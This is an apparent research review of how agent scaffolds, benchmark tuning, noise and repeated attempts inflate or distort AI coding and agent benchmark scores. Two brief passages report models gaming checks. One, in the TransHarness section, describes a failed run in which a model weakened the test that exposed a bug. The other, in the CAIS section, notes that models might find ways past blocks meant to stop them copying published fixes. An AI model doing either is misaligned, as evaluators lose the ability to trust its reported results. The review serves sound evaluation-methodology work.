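Some of those runs broke down. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a run ended normally and left something the grader could use. Kimi K2.7's rate was 17.6 points lower in Codex, and 16.6 points higher in Pi, than the averages for the model and each scaffold would predict. Part of Kimi's gap therefore comes from runs that crashed or produced nothing usable, and that part is weak evidence of how well the model repairs code. MiniMax M3's results need another explanation, because its rate was within four points of the prediction in every scaffold.

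All four models did best in Codex on LOCA-Bench, which tests long plans with a context of 256,000 tokens, so Codex was not a bad scaffold in general. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in Pi. Codex's handling of long contexts is a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a non-profit unrelated to the US government's CAISI), reports that OpenAI's models do better on that benchmark in Codex than in Terminus-2, a plainer scaffold that offers a terminal and no special tools. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the smallest, nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. Each score has a standard error of nearly two points on 731 tasks, so the gap for GPT-5.4 might be partly chance, but the other two are too large for that.

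CAIS used the same hardware for every recorded run. It also hid the later history of each project and blocked GitHub's main addresses, so that models couldn't copy the published fix by the easiest routes. It acknowledges that stronger models may find other ways to do so. The post doesn't include token counts, so Codex may also have used more compute.

### The 28-point gap on GAIA

The most carefully planned of the larger studies is Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published his hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question and extended reasoning switched off. One scaffold was ReAct. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, uses separate roles to plan, act and check the answer. The third writes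 a plan and then carries it out. The main result was a 28-point gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions.

The 28-point gap is hard to use for two reasons. The first is that a software fault cut off some runs of Anthropic's models, including 43 of the 258 runs of Opus 4.7 in its best scaffold. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace regards the larger figure as the corrected one. But the fault occurred when a run had grown long enough for the software to drop earlier material from the context, and long runs probably involve harder questions. Excluding them would then make the scaffold look better than it is, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

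The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The last column of this table compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools. The scores are for the harder questions and exclude the runs that the fault cut off.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap (points) | Gap with the same tools |
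|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

Tools are part of a scaffold, so the gap for Opus 4.7 is still a scaffold effect. But once the tools matched, the model scored almost the same with two different ways of organising the work, which suggests that the tools mattered more than the planning. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so a better search tool could help a model find a published answer as well as work one out. Longer output doesn't explain the gap. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 4,800 output tokens per attempt and the other two scaffolds about 3,000.

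Starace concludes that scaffold effects don't shrink as models improve, since Opus 4.7 has the largest gap. But in the last column, the small Haiku 4.5 is the only Anthropic model with a large gap, which suggests that the effects do shrink among Anthropic's models.

The smaller gaps in the table also need some caution, because the difference between the best and worst of several scores can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best score would still beat the worst by about 5 points on average. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the scaffolds differ, even though its confidence interval lies above zero.

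### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues make the strongest claim for the importance of scaffolds. They analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on benchmarks from coding to web browsing and typically runs each model in one general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. They predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, then found that adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the fit more than adding the model did.

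This doesn't mean that swapping scaffolds changes a score more than swapping models, because the comparison favours the scaffold in two ways. Better models tend to cost more, so a formula that already includes price has accounted for some of the difference between models before the model is added. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the formula can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, whereas each model gets a single effect for all benchmarks.

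The paper warns that the specialised scaffolds may be overfit to their benchmarks, and that it compares them all with one general scaffold, so they will look good if that one is mediocre. Its finding that models and scaffolds interact seems more reliable. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, not much better than the 50% expected from random reordering.

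### Have the gaps shrunk with newer models?

A survey of public scores on SWE-bench Verified gives the impression that they have. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, list results by model and scaffold, including scores that developers report from their own private scaffolds. These rows are for models with more than one result:

| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest | Highest | Gap (points) |
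|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

High scores leave less room for a gap between scaffolds, but this only partly explains why the gap is smaller for some models, because it is also smaller when measured in odds. GPT-4o's odds of solving a task were 2.1 times as high in the best scaffold as in the worst, compared with 1.4 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1 times for Gemini 3 Pro.

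However, the pairings are not controlled, as the survey acknowledges. The 20-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on an entry dated June 2024, while the survey's notes assign other entries to an October 2024 version of the model. Without the June entry, the gap is 4.6 points and the neat decline disappears. The number of scaffolds also falls from six to two. That alone would matter, because the gap between the best and worst scores would be more than twice as large, on average, with six scaffolds as with two.

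Reasoning settings differ too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning. That 2.4-point difference is three times the 0.8-point difference between the higher score and Opus 4.5's result in the far more elaborate OpenHands. Developers' private scaffolds beat public ones by 2 to 4 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to choices such as prompts, selection among candidates and greater use of compute. Only some of that gain would count as elicitation at a fixed budget.

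Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest that the decline is not general. The survey found 20 models on its leaderboard with results from at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Some of the largest gaps were for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. These entries are not controlled either, since teams chose their own prompts and budgets within the benchmark's time limits. Good scaffolds have probably converged on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but there is no sign of this for terminal work.

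### Why the results differ

Weaker models seem to depend more on the scaffold in several of these experiments. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Inkling all had larger gaps between scaffolds than stronger models did under the same conditions, counting only the GAIA scaffolds with matching tools. But the pattern has clear exceptions. CAIS mentions a 25-point gap between Terminus-2 and Codex for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2025. Among the four models tested on the 45 hard repair tasks, the gap was 12 points for the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B, and 32 for the strongest, MiniMax M3. A very weak model may solve so few tasks in any scaffold that the gap can't be large. The scaffold would then matter most for tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which are often the ones that evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about.

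Time limits can explain some individual results but not the overall pattern. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time on 20.7% of attempts in Terminus 2 and on 8.1% in a scaffold called Mux, where it scored ten points higher. Running faster in Mux could account for that whole difference. But Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 18.2% of attempts in both Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and still scored 12 points higher in Terminus-KIRA. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score in a scaffold where it ran out of time on 21.1% of attempts.

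Specialisation fits the evidence better. METR and Dan et al. compared general scaffolds and mostly found small differences. The larger gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come mainly from scaffolds made for one benchmark, and teams that enter the Terminal-Bench leaderboard have an obvious reason to adapt their scaffolds to its tasks. Some entries also use far more text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 with a median input of 79,000 tokens per attempt, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness with 755,000. The leaderboard results can't separate the effect of better design from that of a larger token budget, and only held-out tasks could show how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

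The remaining candidate is co-training, in which a developer trains a model inside its own scaffold until the model is used to that scaffold's tools and formats. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may do this with Claude Code, because Claude models running in it score unusually high on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results.

Models don't reliably do best in their own company's scaffold, as they would if co-training were decisive. OpenAI's models did in the CAIS runs, and GPT-5 got its best Terminal-Bench score in Codex, but Anthropic's models mostly don't follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2 on SWE-Bench Pro, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported, and METR found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 got its lowest score in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got its lowest in Google's own Gemini CLI.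 METR's result for GPT-5 also counts against the pattern. Co-training may well help on some tasks, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect because companies' scaffolds differ in many other ways. A better test would run two versions of a model, one trained inside the scaffold and one not, in both that scaffold and a neutral one.

An evaluator can reduce the problem without knowing how a model was trained. Epoch AI gives every model in its standard scaffold both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool, so that models from either company can edit files in a familiar way. Running the developer's own scaffold alongside a general one is another inexpensive check, and it would have exposed most of the large gaps above. The evaluator should still use development tasks to choose between the two scaffolds.

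A large gap between scaffolds may mostly reflect how badly one of them suited the model, as can happen when a broken scaffold is repaired. The 38-point gap between Kimi K2.7's best and worst scaffolds is a poor guide to how much capability an evaluator has missed after trying several scaffolds that work properly.

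## When is a scaffold tuned to one benchmark?

A scaffold can fit its test too closely without anyone cheating. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined STeP, the scaffold that topped the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points above the next best. They found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks. For example, several tasks involve opening a user's profile on the Reddit copy, and STeP did this by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. The procedure would fail if the site changed how it forms addresses.

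STeP's developers set out to solve a fixed list of known tasks, and the design makes sense for that purpose. But the 35.8% does not measure how well the model can use websites in general.

A specialised scaffold is not necessarily tuned to one benchmark. A code search tool is useless for booking flights, but it helps with almost any software repair, so a gain from it should carry over to new repair tasks. A gain from benchmark tuning shrinks or disappears on new tasks of the same kind. Whether a gain counts as specialisation or benchmark tuning therefore depends on the class of tasks the claim covers. For example, results from a scaffold that handles only Python can reasonably support claims about repairing Python code, but they are weak evidence for claims about programming in general.

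### How ordinary debugging becomes tuning

Builders improve a scaffold mainly by reading failed runs. If the model often submits a patch without running the tests, a prompt that tells it to run them will help on most coding tasks. But if it fails one task because it misreads a date format, adding a line about that format raises the score by one task without making the model better at anything else.

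Many edits fall between these two. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had a model do the debugging automatically on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark of 89 command-line jobs. Among other things, the model produced a memory file of 12 lessons from earlier runs, such as leaving a margin on performance targets and finishing with a check like the one an evaluator would make. This is sound engineering advice, but it helps more on a benchmark where hidden tests enforce a threshold than in most jobs. The memory file alone raised the score from 69.7% to 75.3%, but that increase doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other work.

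A fixed workflow can also suit one format of task. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentless, which always locates the fault, then writes a repair, then validates it. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, it competes with scaffolds that let the model choose its own steps. Such a pipeline suits small patches in Python projects whose test commands are known, and a maintainer of such a project might want exactly that. But it has no obvious way to configure a server or investigate a slow database, so its score is evidence of the model's ability on only a narrow range of tasks.

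Preinstalled tools raise a similar problem. An evaluator who provides standard tools for a hacking exercise is only giving the model what a human contestant would have. If the evaluator adds an obscure decoder because one challenge needs it, the model also gets a hint about how to begin. Evaluators can check for this by asking whether they would have installed the tool before seeing the tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues consider scaffold overfitting a much more serious problem than training data contamination, because a developer can program knowledge of the test into the scaffold. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Few developers would build one, but a long series of small, well-meant patches also tunes a scaffold to the benchmark.

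### Keeping the best of ten

A score can be too high even if none of the edits to the scaffold are tuned to the benchmark. For example, a team might build ten variants of a scaffold, each of which would solve 50% of the tasks on average over many runs. The team runs each variant once. Chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, so one variant might score 48% and another 52%. The team then keeps the variant with the highest score and publishes that score.

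For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore be about 53.1%, and the winner will look 3 points better than it is. The overstatement grows with the number of variants, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good variants tried | Average overstatement of the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
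| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the best does some good. If the true solve rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and the best of ten would score about 4.4 points above the average. Half of the variance would come from true differences, so about 2.2 of those points would be real. The team is right to keep the winner, but should run it again and publish the new score.

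Rerunning a scaffold variant on the same tasks averages out only the random variation between runs. A variant may reliably solve three of the tasks because their solutions happen to suit its tools. It will solve them again when rerun, so this advantage disappears only when the variant is tested on new tasks.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeats of the same set-up. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each combination ten times at each temperature setting (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), for 60,000 runs in total. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

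Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the noise. The software that runs a model still produces tiny numerical differences, and one changed word early on can alter everything after it. In two such runs of one model on the same task, the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then searched for the code in a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts and retry rules as further causes.

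The noise comes mostly from tasks near the limit of what the model can do. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one set-up five times on 32 test scenarios, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

The invented figure of 2 points is therefore slightly high for a benchmark of 500 tasks, but too low for small benchmarks. If the tasks are equally unpredictable, the median of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 3.6 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. With that much variation, if ten equally good scaffolds were each run once, the one with the highest score would look 5.5 points better than it is.

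Averaging over repeated runs is the remedy, but it can take many runs. At the median noise level, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each scaffold, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. They apply only if the two scaffolds were chosen before anyone saw the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results, which has the same effect as choosing the best variant.

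### What to hold out

New tasks can be new in different degrees. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the claim, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those that the builders worked on. They sorted 33 benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
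|---|---|---|
| One task, with no change in conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Examples that differ in kind, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

A random split of SWE-bench's tasks can therefore support a claim about bug reports in the same 12 Python projects. Testing a claim about bug reports in general requires tasks from other projects, preferably in other programming languages too. Testing a claim about programming in general requires other kinds of work, such as writing new features or setting up systems.

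Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even though a stated plan to add one was enough to count. Another 17 had neither a held-out set nor an announced plan to add one.

The survey dates from 2024, and practice has since improved. SWE-Bench Pro has its set of private tasks. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can build a single general-purpose scaffold for several domains, and checks the result on a separate split of tasks. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several more projects from 2026 that keep the tasks for building a scaffold apart from the tasks for testing it. But Meta-Harness, a prominent system for automated scaffold design, still searched for scaffolds and evaluated them on the same Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. The 2024 count no longer represents the field fairly, but these few examples aren't enough to estimate what a new count would find.

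### Training for SWE-bench and testing elsewhere

The most direct test for tuning is to move a system to different tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (August 2026) did this with seven public checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. Other teams had trained these checkpoints on records of models solving SWE-bench-style tasks inside a scaffold. Since training changes the weights, the gains are not elicitation. But a model also learns from the records how to operate a scaffold, so the experiment tests both whether the model became better at programming and whether it became better at one way of working.

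The checkpoints scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench than the models they came from. Shibaev and colleagues then tested them on three new kinds of task from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one or repair a broken one. A fourth test used self-contained programming puzzles. If training had improved general coding ability, scores should have risen at least on the Django tasks. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10.

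These tests ran without a scaffold, which puts models trained to work in one at a disadvantage. Of the new failures, 47% were formatting or parsing errors, such as code wrapped in commands meant for a scaffold. The rest were programming mistakes. Each test was a single run, so the small differences mean little.

An additional experiment shows how much the scaffold mattered. It used the task of writing a missing function, both in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps and without a scaffold:

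| Model | In SWE-agent, 10 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base model | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| 7B, trained on SWE-agent runs | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| 32B base model | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| 32B, trained on SWE-agent runs | 39.6% | 66.6% |

Inside SWE-agent, training greatly improved performance on a task it hadn't targeted. Without the scaffold, training barely helped the larger model and badly hurt the smaller one. The simplest explanation is that the models mainly learned to operate the scaffold quickly. With 75 steps instead of ten, the trained 32B model reached 63.5%, close to its score without a scaffold. The base model wasn't tested with 75 steps, and it might have caught up too.

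But skill learned in one scaffold can carry over to another. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-32B that had been trained in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. In that scaffold, it solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.9% for the model without that training. In a minimal scaffold that no model had trained with, the trained version solved 31.4%. What the model learned did not depend much on R2E-Gym's particular tools, though the tasks were still the kind it had trained on.

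### Automated scaffold search

Automated search keeps the weights fixed and lets a model rewrite the scaffold. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding scaffold edits its own code. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of promising versions, has them modify themselves and keeps only the children that qualify. Because the archive holds many lines of descent, a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a good one later. Successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version by its whole line of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task.

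These systems tune scaffolds faster and more openly than human builders do, which makes tuning easier to study. Lin and colleagues began with a scaffold that offered only a command line. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, one copy of the model analysed the successes and failures, and another edited the tools, prompts, memory and control code. The second copy had to predict which tasks each change would fix or break, and the system reversed changes that didn't work. The best result rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

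All the sources of overstatement apply here, since the system read the failures on the test tasks, edited the scaffold in response and kept the best of ten versions. With two runs per task, the rough noise estimate above falls to about 2.5 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would score almost 4 points above its true level. The versions surely weren't equally good, so we can't conclude that 4 of the 7.3 points are luck, but some probably are.

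Lin and colleagues argue that the scaffold captures general engineering experience, and they ran two transfer tests. In the first, they kept the scaffold unchanged and varied the model or its reasoning setting. Scores rose by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings, and by 5.1, 6.3 and 10.1 points for models from three other companies. This is good evidence that the scaffold doesn't depend on behavior specific to GPT-5.4, but weak evidence against benchmark tuning, because the other models attempted the same 89 tasks and advice that fits those tasks would help any model that can follow it.

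The transfer to SWE-bench Verified is more informative. The score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks in 500 and well within the noise. The new scaffold did use 12% fewer tokens, and two rival methods that had also learned from Terminal-Bench scored slightly below the starting scaffold. A model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks with a bare command line may also have little capability left for a better scaffold to bring out. The result therefore doesn't prove that the 7.3-point gain came from tuning, but it leaves the claim of general engineering experience without much support outside Terminal-Bench.

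Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that automated search did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simple ways of using a comparable amount of compute on the tasks themselves, and that its scaffolds generalised poorly to held-out tasks. But scaffolds evolved for the specific task beat a search baseline with the same budget by 80% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a set of games. This specialisation is useful to someone who wants to solve those puzzles.

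### Gains that do carry over

The best way to show that a scaffold isn't tuned to one benchmark is to build it on one set of tasks and show the gain on another. Xia and colleagues did this more thoroughly than most. They ran each model three times on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and used those 300 runs to improve the scaffold. They then froze it and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long engineering tasks. None of DeepSWE's 91 code repositories appeared among the tasks used to improve the scaffold.

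TransHarness compares a successful and a failed run of the same task to find where the decisions diverged. In one pair, the model repaired a bug in the successful run, but in the failed run it weakened the test that exposed the bug. From this pair, the system derived a rule with a trigger (the model changes a test) and guidance (check the change against the task's requirements). The system then replays each rule on runs from other tasks and rejects it if it would trigger almost everywhere, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A separate review rejects guidance that depends on the solution to the original task.

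They tested three models on both benchmarks, each in a simple scaffold and in its developer's own scaffold. All twelve scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by 3.5 on average. The evidence for any single gain is weak. For the two highest-scoring set-ups, the 95% confidence intervals include zero (−2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4). Chance is a less likely explanation for all twelve gains together, although the comparisons share tasks and so are not independent.

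Xia and colleagues also gave the same runs, model and starting scaffold to three other search methods. The table shows the results on DeepSWE, where the starting scaffold scored 73.2%. "Rescued" is the share of all attempts that changed from failure to success, and "broken" is the share that changed from success to failure.

| Method | Score | Rescued | Broken | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
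| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for building, so an evaluator who looked only at those tasks would have mistaken a loss for an improvement. The comparison may make TransHarness look somewhat better than it is. TransHarness's own designers ran it, and they tested a candidate that RRSI would have rejected, because none had passed RRSI's acceptance rule. Some attempts would also have switched between success and failure because of noise, even with the same scaffold.

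All four methods rescued about the same share of attempts and differed mainly in how many they broke. If the starting scaffold solves a share p of the tasks, and the new one rescues a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, then

net change = (1 − p) × r − p × q

At p = 73.2%, the net change is positive only if q is less than 0.37 times r. At p = 30%, it can be positive even if q is more than twice r. So advice that fits one benchmark and is harmless or distracting elsewhere can raise a weak set-up's score on new tasks while lowering a strong one's.

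The form of the advice mattered too. When Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but used a fixed correction instead of the instruction to re-examine the evidence, the DeepSWE score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below the starting scaffold's score. A fixed correction is similar to what a builder writes when patching a prompt for one failed task.

Scaffolds built from more tasks also scored higher on DeepSWE. Those built from 25 and 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the starting scaffold, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored 1.2 and 3.2 points above it. These differences are small relative to the noise, but the trend is plausible because a rule drawn from a few tasks is more likely to reflect their quirks. A team that develops a scaffold on part of a benchmark as small as Cybench may therefore have too few examples to tell a general weakness of the model from a quirk of the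 benchmark.

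## How much comes from more compute and more attempts?

Even when a new scaffold's gain carries over to new tasks, little of it may come from better design. The new scaffold may make more attempts or run for longer, and a plain scaffold given the same attempts and compute might have scored just as well. To separate the effect of design, we need to know how much extra attempts and compute raise the score on their own.

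### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.3, five attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks, so it depends on how the successes are spread as well as on the average p. Here are two invented benchmarks on which a model scores 30% with one attempt:

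| Attempts | Every task has p = 0.3 | Half the tasks have p = 0.6, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

On the second benchmark, half of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model never solves, so calculating a pass@5 score from a pass@1 score also requires the results for each task.

Real software benchmarks look more like the second column. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 times on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, always in the same scaffold (Moatless Tools). The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58%, more than the model solved with 250.

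*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the runs on 266 of these issues and finds that the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−0.12, where k is the number of attempts. Each doubling of k therefore removes only about 8% of the remaining failures. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the exponent is −0.34 and each doubling removes about 21%.

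Even if gains from extra attempts grow slowly, they can be large compared with the effect of a scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, going from one attempt to five with the same scaffold added nearly 14 points, which is more than most of the gaps between well-built general scaffolds.

Pass@k stops being a useful measure of skill when the number of attempts is very large. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. In their tests, Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. Many of those problems have short answers, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

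Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs also takes some care. If a task's true success rate is 30% and a team runs it ten times, putting the observed rate into the formula gives 76% for five attempts on average, instead of 83%. The standard estimator avoids this bias by considering every set of k runs that one could draw from the N runs and taking the share with at least one success. With c successes, it is

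pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. If three of ten runs succeed, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 92%. That is too high for this task, but other batches of ten runs would give estimates that are too low, and the errors cancel on average.

### Who picks the winning attempt

Pass@k assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A check that always gets this right is called an oracle. A CTF solver often has one, since it can submit a flag and learn at once whether it is right. It can then stop at the first success, so with p = 0.3 and a limit of five attempts, it makes 2.8 attempts on average.

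On SWE-bench, a system that makes five attempts uses compute on all five and then has to choose one patch to submit without seeing the hidden tests. This makes one of the headline comparisons in *Large Language Monkeys* misleading. Brown and colleagues compared their 56% score with 43%, the best single-attempt score at the time, but they used the hidden tests to find the correct patch among 250 attempts. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the research group behind the paper, later noted that a system benefits from many attempts only if it can select a correct one.

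Without an oracle, a system has several ways to choose:

- **Majority vote** picks the most common answer. It costs almost nothing beyond the attempts themselves, but the answers must be comparable. Two patches that fix the same bug rarely have identical text, so the system would have to group them by what they do, which means running them.
- **A learned ranker** (often called a reward model) is a model trained to score answers. Someone has to train it, and it has to read every candidate, which for a patch may include a good deal of the surrounding code.
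- **Filtering by visible tests** discards patches that fail the tests already in the codebase or tests that the model wrote itself. Running tests uses few tokens but takes machine time, and existing tests often don't cover the reported bug.

More attempts help a majority vote only up to a point. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, further attempts make the vote more likely to choose it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of a set of maths problems with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest improvement Brown and colleagues got from using voting or reward models to choose an answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

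Filtering has a similar ceiling, which a short calculation shows. Suppose the visible tests pass every correct patch and also a share f of the wrong ones, and the system submits a random patch from those that pass. The share of all patches that pass is s = p + (1 − p)f, and the chance of submitting a correct one is

(p / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

At p = 0.3, tests that catch half of the wrong patches raise the score from 30% to 46% with five attempts, while an oracle would raise it to 83%. At least one of the five patches almost always passes these tests, so even a thousand attempts would leave the score at 46%. Tests that catch 90% of the wrong patches would give 73% with five attempts and at most 81% with more. For hard repairs, better tests may therefore raise the score more than further attempts.

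A run that looks like one attempt can also contain several. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. The extra submissions added 14.4 points to the first submission's score on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, averaged over runs with and without feedback on whether an answer was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the gain came within three or four submissions. The total gain there was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

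The condition without feedback still relied on an oracle, because the grader gave credit if any submission was correct, even though the model didn't know which one was. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission in a secondary analysis, results fell on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, they often moved on to a worse one.

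### Retries as the missing control

Kapoor and colleagues asked whether elaborate scaffolds beat plain repetition. They took three published scaffolds for HumanEval that debug their code, reflect on errors or search through alternative solutions, and compared them with simple strategies:

- Retry calls the model again, up to five times, whenever its code fails the example tests that come with the problem.
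- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way, so that the attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate scaffolds, and the difference was not significant. Of the three elaborate scaffolds, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The strategies used only tests that come with the problem, so their scores don't depend on an oracle that a real user would lack.

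Kapoor and colleagues' result means that researchers can't credit a gain to reflection until they have compared the scaffold with retries at the same cost. It doesn't show that debugging and reflection are useless, because HumanEval problems are short, and an example test is good evidence of whether a short function works. They accept that such methods may help on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench, where a model that starts over has to find the right file again.

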